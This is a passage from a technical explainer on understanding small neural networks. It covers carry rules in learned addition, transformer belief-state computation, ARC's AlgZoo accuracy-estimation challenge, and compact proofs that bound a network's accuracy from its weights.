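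The strengths of the modes in that table hint at what such a measurement might find. Most form a smooth bulk around zero, as they would in a table of random numbers, but many lie well outside it. Karkada and colleagues take these outliers to be the part that carries meaning. If they are right, the bulk may be structureless noise, and the open question is how many of the outliers have a pattern that some symmetry predicts.

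## Tasks with partial structure: carrying, hidden states and ordering

A few families of words, such as the months, have approximate symmetry, but most of a vocabulary probably doesn't. Small algorithmic tasks can also be partly symmetric. Adding long numbers, tracking a hidden random process and finding the second-largest number in a list all have some regularity that a description could use. These tasks make cleaner tests than text because researchers can calculate the best possible answer to every input and compare the network's output with it.

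### Carrying

Ordinary addition is as symmetric as modular addition, since raising one number by 1 always raises the sum by 1. Writing the numbers in digits hides this symmetry, because adding 1 can change one digit, as from 13 to 14, or three, as from 199 to 200. A network could avoid digits by having a separate input for every number, as Gromov's formula does, but adding numbers of up to six digits would then require a million inputs for each addend.

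Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, studied how carrying restores the symmetry. Take two-digit numbers in base 3, where 12 means 1 × 3 + 2, or five. To add (n₂, n₁) and (m₂, m₁), compute

s₁ = n₁ + m₁

s₂ = n₂ + m₂ + f(n₁, m₁)

with both sums modulo 3. The carry function f gives the amount to carry for each pair of right-hand digits. If f is always 0, the two columns are separate clocks with three positions each, and adding 01 three times leads back to 00. With the usual carry, adding 01 three times gives 10, and it takes nine additions to return to 00. Carrying therefore joins two small clocks into one large one.

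Other carry functions do this too. For the result to be a group, (n + m) + p must equal n + (m + p), and in the left column this requires

f(n, m) + f(n + m, p) = f(m, p) + f(n, m + p).

Mathematicians call a function with this property a cocycle. In base 3, three carry functions have the property and also make the two-digit numbers equivalent to a clock of nine:

| Digits added | Usual carry | Carry of 0 or 2 | Mixed carry |
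|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 + 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 + 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

For 12 + 02, the right-hand digit of the answer is always 1. The left-hand digit is 1 plus the carry, so the three rules give 21, 11 and 01. Carrying 0 or 2 is the same as ordinary addition with the symbols 1 and 2 exchanged. The mixed carry belongs to balanced ternary, a number system in which the symbol 2 stands for −1. Base b has b^(b − 2) valid rules for two digits, which gives 16 in base 4, 125 in base 5 and 100 million in base 10.

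Many of these rules are not associative on longer numbers. With one of the rules for base 4, (001 + 002) + 003 is 322 but 001 + (002 + 003) is 022. The usual carry is associative at any length, as is every other rule that carries only one non-zero value.

Dawes and colleagues trained recurrent networks on each of the rules in bases 3, 4 and 5. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, at each step. Here the hidden state had only as many numbers as the base. The networks received the digits in pairs from right to left and had to give each digit of the answer before seeing the next pair.

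After training on three-digit numbers, networks that learned rules with a single non-zero carry value made almost no errors on six-digit numbers and remained accurate up to ten digits. Networks that learned some of the rules with several carry values, including the mixed carry in base 3, also did fairly well. The others did worse, and the gap widened as the numbers got longer. Across all the rules, the best accuracy on six-digit numbers had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how often the rule satisfied (n + m) + p = n + (m + p).

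It is hard to tell from this whether networks favour symmetry or just simplicity, because the rules that work at any length also have the simplest carry tables. Accuracy correlated almost as strongly with a measure of how jagged the table is (−0.87). The set-up also supplied some of the structure, since a recurrent network uses the same weights for every column and the digits arrived in the order that carrying requires. The network therefore only had to learn to add one column and handle the carry.

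The representation of the digits also affected how fast networks learned. When Dawes and colleagues gave neighbouring digits in base 5 similar inputs, networks learned to carry 1 or 4 faster than to carry 2 or 3. When they arranged the digits in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3 instead, networks learned to carry 2 or 3 faster. In a follow-up, Dawes (2025) trained an even simpler type of recurrent network on the usual carry in every base from 3 to 10, and it also reached nearly perfect accuracy on six-digit numbers.

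These experiments show which rules networks can learn but not how the weights implement them, so they provide no counterpart to Gromov's formula. Researchers studying transformers have mostly broken addition into steps. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) divides five-digit addition into subtasks such as adding a pair of digits, using a carry and passing it on. According to the paper, each digit of the answer depends on its own column and the two columns before it.

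We can calculate how many cases that account leaves unexplained. A column passes on a carry from further right only if its digits add up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten for random decimal digits. Two adjacent columns both add up to 9 one time in a hundred, and in those cases the three columns aren't enough to determine the answer. The description is therefore near-exact on random numbers but fails on a sum such as 99,999 + 1.

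Other work has located the carry inside a network without giving a formula for it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a transformer on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. The model stored the carry and predicted the next digit at the position of the space. The paper suggests that large pretrained models may lack a systematic carry because their training data never required them to learn one.

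### Belief states

A carry is a small piece of memory that the network can compute exactly. In many prediction tasks, the quantity worth remembering is uncertain. A hidden Markov process, a standard model of this situation, moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens. The observer's best summary of the past is a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given all the tokens so far.

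Mess3 is a process with three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, it moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the new state's own token with probability α, and otherwise emits one of the other two tokens, chosen with equal probability. If x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, an observer who starts with no information assigns the states probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) after seeing token 0. To update on a second 0, the observer first accounts for a possible move, which gives (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). The observer then multiplies each entry by the probability that its state emits a 0 and rescales, which gives (0.73, 0.13, 0.13).

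Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Plotting the beliefs for all possible sequences produces a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reported that a linear map recovers this fractal from the residual stream of transformers trained to predict the next token. This doesn't explain how the network computes the beliefs. The computation is puzzling because each belief update starts from the previous belief, whereas an attention layer processes all the earlier tokens at once.

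Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention layer could do instead. An attention head adds up separate contributions from earlier positions, so the natural approximation is to start from the belief held before seeing any tokens and add one correction per token, each calculated as if that token were the only evidence.

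For Mess3 these corrections are simple. A state with probability P before a move has probability (1 − 2x)P + x(1 − P) afterwards, which multiplies its difference from 1/3 by ζ = 1 − 3x. So a token seen n steps ago contributes ζⁿ times what it contributes when new. Comparing this with the attention formula gives two predictions. Attention to a token n steps back should be proportional to ζⁿ, whatever the tokens are, and the OV circuit should turn each token into a vector pointing towards its own corner of the triangle.

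Piotrowski and colleagues found both in trained one-layer transformers. For x = 0.15, attention fell by a factor of about 0.55 per step. The vector lengths and embedding positions also matched the theory, except for the scale of the first two embeddings.

The sum of separate corrections gives repeated evidence too much weight, so it differs from the true belief. The table shows the probability of the state that favours token 0, calculated both ways for x = 0.15 and α = 0.6.

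| Tokens seen | True belief | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0, 0 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| A long run of 0s | 0.82 | 0.93 |

In the trained networks, the residual stream after attention formed a fractal close to the one predicted from these sums. The MLP then transformed it into the fractal of true beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for this second step, so their account explains the attention layer much better than the whole network. The attention match was closest when α was between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worsened outside that range.

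The theory also predicted that a single attention head would fall short when x is greater than 1/3. The process then usually leaves its current state, and ζ is negative, so a token is evidence for its own state now, against it one step later, and for it again the step after. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce these alternating signs. Transformers with one head learned an incomplete version of the geometry and predicted less well. With two heads, one handled the even distances and the other the odd ones, and their vectors pointed in opposite directions.

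### How much depends on the symmetry of Mess3?

Relabelling Mess3's three states and their tokens in the same way leaves the process unchanged, so it has the same symmetry group as an equilateral triangle. Because of this symmetry, a single number, ζ, describes how all evidence fades.

The underlying formula requires much less. Piotrowski and colleagues derive it for any process whose table of transition probabilities is diagonalisable, and almost all such tables are. Each mode of the table fades at its own rate λ, so a token seen n steps ago contributes λⁿ times its original amount in that mode. The corrections are exact up to a decomposition, in the sense used for deep linear networks.

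Without the symmetry, the link to attention is more complicated. Suppose evidence in one direction fades by a factor of 0.8 per step and evidence in another by a factor of 0.3, so the combined correction changes direction as it ages. A single head can't reproduce that, because it gives each token one fixed vector and can only change its length. It would generally take one head per rate, and more for rates that are negative or complex. Piotrowski and colleagues tested only Mess3, and they warn that the match with individual heads fails even there when the first layer has many heads.

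Symmetry reduces the number of heads and rates in this description, but the method doesn't require it. The method does need a known process that generated the data, and nobody knows such a process for ordinary text. Piotrowski and colleagues note that language, unlike Mess3, has a hierarchical structure and rules out most sequences of words.

### Measuring how well someone understands a network

Finding the second-largest number in a list has a different kind of structure. All positions are equivalent, since rearranging the list rearranges the answer in the same way. But a recurrent network processes positions differently because it reads the numbers one at a time and must store the early ones for longer.

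In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks to make AI systems safer, published *AlgZoo*, a set of recurrent networks and transformers for this and similar tasks. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC believes it more or less fully understands those with up to 32 parameters, but it has failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

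That claim requires a definition of understanding. For ARC, explaining one of these networks means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, deduced from the weights. Someone who knows only that a network chooses among ten positions might estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent, which is a mechanistic estimate, though a very poor one.

ARC judges estimates in two ways. The practical one is mean squared error against compute, which measures how close an estimate comes to the true accuracy for a given amount of calculation. The baseline is random sampling, which is hard to beat. For a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, 10,000 random inputs give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

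The stricter measure is surprise accounting, which Hilton introduced in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). It counts surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. Finding that a weight has the sign an explanation needs adds one bit. Finding that two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. The total also includes any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy once the explanation is known.

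ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network, which can't exceed the number of bits in its weights. This rules out explanations that only list the network's correct answers. Testing 1,000 pairs of numbers one at a time, and finding every answer right, would add about 1,000 bits to the total, while ten weights stored at 32 bits each hold only 320 bits.

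### Ten parameters, worked through

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons and is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution.

The analysis begins with an exact rewriting. Multiplying everything that enters a ReLU neuron by a positive number, and dividing everything that leaves it by the same number, changes nothing. ARC used this to make the two input weights +1 and −1. Call the neurons "up" and "down". After the first number, up holds x₀ if it is positive, and down holds its size if it is negative. After the second number, their new values are

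up = ReLU(x₁ − k₁·(old up) + m₁·(old down))

down = ReLU(−x₁ + m₂·(old up) − k₂·(old down)).

In the trained network, k₁ and k₂ lie between 0 and 1, and m₁ and m₂ are at least 1. The four output weights matter only through the difference between the two scores, which is

Δ = B·down − A·up,

where A and B are positive. The network picks the second number as the smaller one when Δ is positive, so it is right if Δ always has the same sign as x₀ − x₁.

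Because each neuron is either on or off, Δ is a linear function within each of six regions:

| x₀ | x₁ | Active neurons | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above m₂x₀ | Up | −A(x₁ − k₁x₀) |
| Positive | Between k₁x₀ and m₂x₀ | Both | (Ak₁ + Bm₂)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
| Positive | Below k₁x₀ | Down | B(m₂x₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | Above k₂x₀ | Up | −A(x₁ − m₁x₀) |
| Negative | Between m₁x₀ and k₂x₀ | Both | (Am₁ + Bk₂)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
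| Negative | Below m₁x₀ | Down | B(k₂x₀ − x₁) |

The network is always right where only one neuron is active. For example, in the top row, x₁ is larger than m₂x₀ and therefore larger than x₀, so the negative Δ is correct. The network can make mistakes only where both neurons are active, because those regions contain the line x₀ = x₁. There, it is right on both sides of the line only if the two coefficients are equal, for example if Ak₁ + Bm₂ = A + B. In the trained network, they agree to about 1 part in 2,048.

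We can calculate the error rate from this figure. A pair of standard Gaussian numbers is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane, so the error rate is the fraction of a full circle that lies between the line x₀ = x₁ and the line where the network changes its answer. Near 45 degrees, a slope mismatch of 1/2,048 makes an angle of half that many radians. The lines enclose two opposite wedges, which together span 1/2,048 of a radian. Dividing by 2π gives an error rate of 1 in about 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this accurately by sampling would take tens of thousands of examples.

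The surprise adds up as follows:

- 10 bits for the signs of the ten weights
- 4 bits for whether each of k₁, k₂, m₁ and m₂ is above or below 1
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each region with one active neuron
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

The rescaling adds no bits because it works for any weights. Given the estimate, the accuracy itself adds almost no surprise, so the total is around 40 bits. (The formulas in the table show that the comparisons in the third item follow from the sizes in the second, so 36 bits might be enough.) ARC finds it plausible that training used about this much optimisation, since it probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal.

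ARC constructed a version by hand with k₁, k₂, m₁ and m₂ set to 1 and every output weight set to +1 or −1. This makes Δ equal to 2(x₀ − x₁) everywhere, so the network is never wrong. The trained weights only have to balance, so m₂ can exceed 1 if k₁ is below 1 by the right amount.

This explanation lists all the cases and checks each one, without using any symmetry of the task. The only symmetry it uses is that of the Gaussian inputs, which turns the error rate into an angle. It is a small counterexample to the claim that exactness comes only from group symmetry. Unlike the solutions for deep linear networks, it covers a trained ReLU network that sets its own gates. However, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of inputs the network reads. ARC calls the method brute force and would not accept it as an explanation of a much deeper network.

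### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters, and takes three numbers as input. It is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Even at this size, checking every region separately would involve too much surprise to count as understanding. ARC found approximate symmetries in the trained weights and used them to treat similar regions together.

Different sets of these symmetries gave two estimates of the accuracy, one of which took less computation than the other. Both roughly matched the efficiency of random sampling. ARC thinks the explanation more or less amounts to full understanding but is less sure than in the smaller case. The analysis also led to a hand-built network with 99.99 per cent accuracy. Symmetry was useful again, although it was only approximate and ARC had to find it in the weights.

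The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Each neuron can be on or off at each of ten steps, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, though most can never occur. There were still too many cases to list, so ARC looked for individual neurons whose function it could identify.

Neurons 2 and 4 turned out to be almost independent of the rest. When the network reads a number x, their new values are approximately

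neuron 2 = (old neuron 2) + (old neuron 4)

neuron 4 = ReLU(x − (old neuron 2) − (old neuron 4)).

Their sum is the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. For the numbers 1, 3, 2 and 5:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
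| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 computes how far the latest number falls below the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest one, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. These leave-one-out maxima are useful because the maximum drops to the second-largest value only when the number left out is the largest. ARC extended the idea to a hand-built network with 22 hidden neurons, which computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time.

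ARC could not match the remaining 11 neurons of the trained network to neurons of the hand-built one. Most of the 11 have strong connections to many other neurons. The formulas for the other five neurons are approximate, and their errors are more serious for the more complex neurons. Although ARC knew one way to solve the task and had found parts of it in the weights, it could not use this knowledge to estimate the network's accuracy well.

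ARC therefore posted a challenge to devise a method that estimates this network's accuracy mechanistically and matches random sampling in mean squared error for the same amount of compute. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests testing the method on many copies of the network with noise added to their weights. ARC would regard success on most of the larger networks in the collection as a major research breakthrough.

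### What readers found

Several readers took up the network in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow the formula

a(δ) × (largest number so far) + b(δ) × (second-largest so far, or 0 if it is negative),

where δ is the number of steps since the largest number appeared and each neuron has its own a and b. The formula accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variation in these neurons, but only about 95 per cent for some subsets of the data. The reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produce this pattern. The formula also leaves out most of the other neurons and doesn't explain how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

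Keane went further, describing the hidden state as moving along a spiral as the network reads its input. Its final angle indicates how long ago the important numbers arrived, and the output weights convert that angle into a position. A shift about a quarter of the size indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

Keane also noticed that the pattern of active neurons becomes quite stable once a large number has arrived. If we know the pattern, we can replace every ReLU with a fixed gate, as in gated linear networks, and multiply the remaining steps into a single matrix. Each possible pair of positions for the two largest numbers has its own matrix, for a total of 90. The matrices are simpler than their size suggests. Three modes account for 94 to 98 per cent of the variation in the output scores when the largest number comes first, and one mode accounts for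 87 to 93 per cent when the second-largest comes first.

A commenter asked Keane to use the argument to estimate the accuracy, and pointed out that this would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane responded with code that calculates the final hidden state from the two largest numbers and their positions, but was not sure that it answered the request.

The reason it doesn't may be that Keane's calculation leaves out the eight smaller numbers. Another observation in the comments is that setting those eight to zero raises the network's accuracy to 100 per cent, so the 4.7 per cent of answers it gets wrong depend on them. An account of the two largest numbers can explain how the network succeeds, but estimating its accuracy also requires working out how often the smaller numbers interfere.

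Nobody appears to have published a method that meets the challenge. ARC has called its work on these three networks a warm-up for general methods that would calculate such estimates automatically, whether or not a person could follow the reasoning. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who came back to lead the organisation, wrote that such methods depend on two bets. One is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, which he thinks is less likely than not.

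## Proving a network's accuracy from an incomplete explanation

Unlike a mechanistic estimate, a proved lower bound can't overstate a network's accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced grading explanations by such bounds. They argued that understanding how a network works should lead to a short proof of a bound close to its true accuracy. The explanation can be incomplete, but the proof must then allow for any reduction in accuracy that the omitted parts could cause.

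Two ways of proving a bound on a network's accuracy require no understanding of how it works. Accuracy is at least 0 per cent by definition, and running the network on every possible input gives the exact figure. Running it on only some inputs gives a bound in between. For example, running an accurate network on half the inputs proves that it is right on at least about 50 per cent of all inputs. An explanation is useful if it leads to a better bound than a partial run that uses the same amount of computation.

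Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and the argument shows that the bound holds whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof. The run is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Time spent studying the network beforehand doesn't count, because nobody has to repeat it to check the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), an outside assessment of the method, treats the tightness of the bound as a measure of an explanation's accuracy and the shortness of the proof as a measure of the explanation's simplicity.

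### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried the idea on a small transformer with 8,320 weights, one attention head and no MLP. It receives a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The researchers trained 151 copies of the network from different random starts, and the copies were right on 99.92 per cent of lists on average.

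The output of such a network splits exactly into tables, as in the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues. The tables show a simple mechanism:

- **Attention grows with size.** One mode of the QK table is about 620 times as strong as the next. It makes the attention score rise by about 1.24 for each step up in the number attended to, so every number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.
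- **The head copies what it attends to.** In the OV table, each number from about 7 up raises its own score more than any other. Only one list in 7,000 consists entirely of smaller numbers.

The order of the list and the direct path that skips the head have almost no effect. For the list 30, 29, 29, 29, these averages give the 30 1/(1 + 3 × 0.29), or 53 per cent, of the attention. The largest number therefore gets most of the attention even when all the others are only slightly smaller.

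This task has less symmetry than modular addition. Rearranging the list doesn't change the answer, but any relabelling that changes the 64 numbers breaks their order by size. The description of the attention relies on that order rather than on a group symmetry among the numbers.

### Three proofs and what they cost

Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies: brute force, one "cubic" strategy and 100 variants that need less computation. "Cubic" describes how the computation grows with the number of tokens, here 64. The figures below are averages over the 151 networks, and the last column shows how many numbers from the network each proof still has to use unexplained.

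| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.702 | 2¹³ |

Brute force makes no assumptions about the network. It leaves 2³⁰ numbers unexplained, 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million lists.

The cubic proof uses the split into paths to avoid checking most lists. Take the list 12, 30, 5, 7. The network reads its answer at the last position, so keep the 7 and the largest number, 30, fixed. The network makes a mistake if some wrong answer scores higher than 30. Multiplying that difference in scores by the denominator of the softmax, which is positive, doesn't change its sign. Apart from small position effects, the result is a sum with one term for each number in the list. Write f(12) and f(5) for two of these terms and r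 for the rest. Then three related lists give

- 12, 30, 5, 7: r + f(12) + f(5)
- 12, 30, 12, 7: r + 2f(12)
- 5, 30, 5, 7: r + 2f(5)

The first total is the average of the other two, so if the wrong answer loses on both of the simpler lists, it must also lose on the mixed one. The program therefore only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers. There are at most 64³ combinations, multiplied by a small factor for repeats.

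Brute force takes about four million times as much computation as the cubic proof, but the proof's accuracy bound is 4.6 percentage points lower. The network answers correctly on nearly all the lists the proof fails to certify. The program assumes the least favourable order for each list, and it accepts a mixed list only if all the related simpler lists pass. The program's tables contain about 12,800 numbers, more than the network has weights, so the proof shortens the description of the network's behaviour but not yet the description of the network itself.

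Checking every combination of three numbers would take too much computation for the sub-cubic proof, so the program uses the finding that attention depends mainly on size. It sets a gap and treats all numbers at least that far below the largest as one group. It assumes that the group draws as much attention as its most distracting member and damages the output as much as its most harmful member, even if these are different numbers. Lists with a number inside the gap don't count towards the bound. A gap of 5, for example, would exclude 23 per cent of all lists before any other loss.

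Taking worst cases separately can give a much looser bound when two quantities depend on the same thing. Suppose one quantity is 10 when the last number is odd, another is −10 when it is odd, and both are 0 when it is even. They always sum to 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the average part of one quantity into the other before taking their worst cases separately. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound is only 0.349.

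Brute force on lists of four numbers takes only a minute or so, Gross told Filan (2025) in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Shorter proofs matter more for longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues put at 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. Using the cubic strategy, they proved an average accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent in under two minutes. Testing random lists is an easier way to estimate accuracy, and they did this for the longer tasks too, but a proof adds certainty and tests whether the explanation accounts for the behaviour.

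### Structureless noise

The sub-cubic proof still multiplies out the QK table, which is a product of four matrices. To avoid that computation, one can separate the strongest patterns in each matrix, multiply those exactly, and bound the rest. The remainders look like structureless noise, and a proof has to show that their product is small without calculating it.

The spread, the largest difference between two entries in the same row, matters because it could shift attention from one number to another. Gross and colleagues bounded it by ignoring signs. For example, multiplying the row (1, −1) by a matrix whose two rows are both (3, 0) gives (0, 0), which has a spread of 0. Ignoring the minus sign gives a bound of 1 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 6.

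For one of the trained networks, different ways of limiting the spread gave these results:

| Method | Limit on the spread |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices and measure it | 1.8 |
| Multiply them out and double the largest entry | 2.0 |
| Ignore signs in one multiplication | 5.7 |
| Ignore signs in every multiplication | 97 |

The last figure is more than 50 times the true one because the errors compound. If 32 terms of size 1 have random signs, the size of their sum is typically about 5.7, but it can be as large as 32. A product of four matrices involves three rounds of such sums, and the proof has to assume the worst case in each round.

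These scores are divided by √32 before the softmax, after which the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 1.24. The real noise is about a quarter of this gap, while the bound of 97 is about 14 times the gap. With that bound, a proof can't rule out that noise gives 37 a higher attention score than 50. As a rough check, only 37 per cent of lists have no number that is 1 to 14 less than the largest. The strategies that use the recursive bound prove an accuracy of 0.316 on average, or 0.283 if they also use a bound for the direct path that takes less computation.

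For a network this small, that sacrifice saves almost no computation, since these proofs also take about 2²¹ operations. But the number of operations they need to check the attention grows more slowly as the network gets larger.

### Is the explanation or the standard of proof to blame?

The measured spread shows that the noise in the QK table is harmless. "Attention grows with size, and the rest is noise" is a good explanation of this part of the network, but the accuracy bound falls because nobody has a way to prove with little computation that the rest is noise. Gross and colleagues count the lack of a reason as a gap in understanding, and argue that difficulties with proofs are really difficulties in understanding networks.

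However, they also suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why random errors don't compound. If they are right, the bound would be low because a proof demands certainty, and studying the network further wouldn't raise it. Gross gave Filan a similar example from geometry. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but proving this for a particular collection generally means comparing every pair.

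Other losses seem to come from gaps in the explanation. Gross and colleagues never worked out how the network copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions, so all their proofs multiply out the OV table. They also found that, among proofs of the same length, the bound was usually tighter for networks whose QK table was closer to a single mode, where the simplified account of attention was more accurate. A low bound can therefore have either cause, and telling which requires looking at the separate error terms.

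Gross described two ways to reduce the problem by changing the network. Fine-tuning could suppress noise that serves no purpose. Some apparent noise in one circuit comes from another useful circuit, so training can't simply remove it. In that case, arranging the vectors systematically could make their overlap easier to bound. Another option is to give up certainty and estimate the noise's average effect.

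### A hidden layer that adds up rectangles

The largest-number network has no MLP, and Gross regards nonlinear steps as the hardest part of a network to compress. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a transformer that adds numbers modulo 59. Its attention weights are fixed and equal for both inputs, so the nonlinear computation happens in its 512 ReLU neurons.

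Yip and colleagues found a way to treat many ReLU neurons together, even though a ReLU can't be multiplied out like the square in Gromov's formula. Most neurons mainly use one frequency k, which here includes the factor 2π/59. Apart from a common factor, a neuron with phase φ computes ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) for the inputs a and b, and its weight to the answer c is cos(kc + 2φ). The output phase is twice the input phase, which is Gromov's rule φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ when both inputs have the same phase.

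If we place the neurons along an axis according to φ, each contributes a rectangle under a curve. With more and more evenly spread neurons, the total approaches the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken from −π to π. To check this, set θ = k(a + b)/2 + φ, which turns the second cosine into cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)). The part that contains sin 2θ cancels by symmetry. What remains is cos(k(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is ⅔. The result is the same wave that Gromov's formula produces.

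The MLP is therefore a numerical approximation to an integral that has a closed form. In the main network studied, the approximation error was between 3 and 5 per cent for the four frequencies it used. The proved upper limits on this error were much larger, from 48 to 70 per cent, but calculating them took little computation, in proportion to the number of weights. Both sets of figures are for the absolute-value half of the ReLU; the other half is linear and easy to tabulate. The proved limits apply to the error in the MLP's output and don't directly give the network's accuracy.

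The gap arises much as it did for the attention table. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so each rectangle's width limits its error. Some rectangles are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to prove how much they cancel.

The analysis was repeated on 151 networks. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. For 82 per cent of the frequencies in those 100 networks, the measured errors were below 10 per cent. The median proved error bound in these cases was 40 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a simpler bound that ignores the integral.

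Studying the MLP in this detail also helped explain how the network handles pairs of inputs for which the common factor, |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, is close to zero. A factor that small should give the network low confidence in its answer. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also contain a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, and that this wave's contribution favours the correct answer for exactly those pairs.

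### Testing rival explanations

Proofs can also help decide between explanations of the same network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 ReLU networks to combine two reorderings of five objects. Five objects have 120 reorderings, so the full table of combinations has 14,400 entries.

Chughtai and colleagues (2023) observed that each neuron in such a network uses a single irrep, and proposed that the network multiplies the irrep's matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) observed that a neuron treats sets of reorderings alike, for example all those that send the first object to the third place. Wu and colleagues later found a structure that accounts for both observations. For one irrep with four-by-four matrices, the network uses five evenly spaced points on a sphere, and each reordering of the objects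 reorders these points in the same way. The network needs at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points, so at least 25 in all.

To test this account, they built an idealised copy of each network that follows the account exactly. By symmetry, the copy's correct answer leads by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so one run is enough to find that margin. They then calculated an upper bound on how far the real network's scores could differ from the copy's, and counted the pairs for which the difference was too small to change the answer.

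This gave a bound of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks and took about a third as long as brute force. For most of the rest, the bound was close to zero. A proof based on the sets that Stander and colleagues described gave a bound of 0 per cent for all 100 networks.

When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that many did not fit their explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same for all neurons in a circuit varied, and others lacked neurons for some pairs of points. The average bound was 91.7 per cent among the 55 networks with neither problem. All 100 networks matched the two earlier observations, so those observations alone would not have revealed these problems.

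A bound of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues point out that the sets do exist in the weights, and that the way they turned the idea into a proof may have been too pessimistic. A good bound is much stronger evidence in favour, because a valid proof cannot overstate the accuracy, however the explanation is translated.

Their account also suggests why networks learn some irreps more often than others. Two irreps of this group have four-by-four matrices, but the smallest suitable set has five points for one and ten for the other, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons or 100. Networks learn the irrep that needs 25 neurons much more often. The explanation for squaring networks given by He and colleagues, that larger irreps start with more random weight, wouldn't distinguish between two irreps of the same size.

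### Towards language models

The group proof was short because symmetry let one run cover 14,400 cases. Larger models have no such shortcut, and until recently researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Compact Proofs* (Topos Institute, 2024), a talk by Gross's team, lists noise and exponential growth with the number of layers among the open problems for scaling.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to produce the proofs automatically. A crosscoder is a network trained to describe another network's activations, across many layers at once, as combinations of a few features from a long list. The proof starts from the answer these features predict and limits the error layer by layer:

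error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + (new error in the layer)

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the distance between two inputs. If K were 3 in each of four layers, the bound would multiply an initial error by 81, even if the layers shrank that error.

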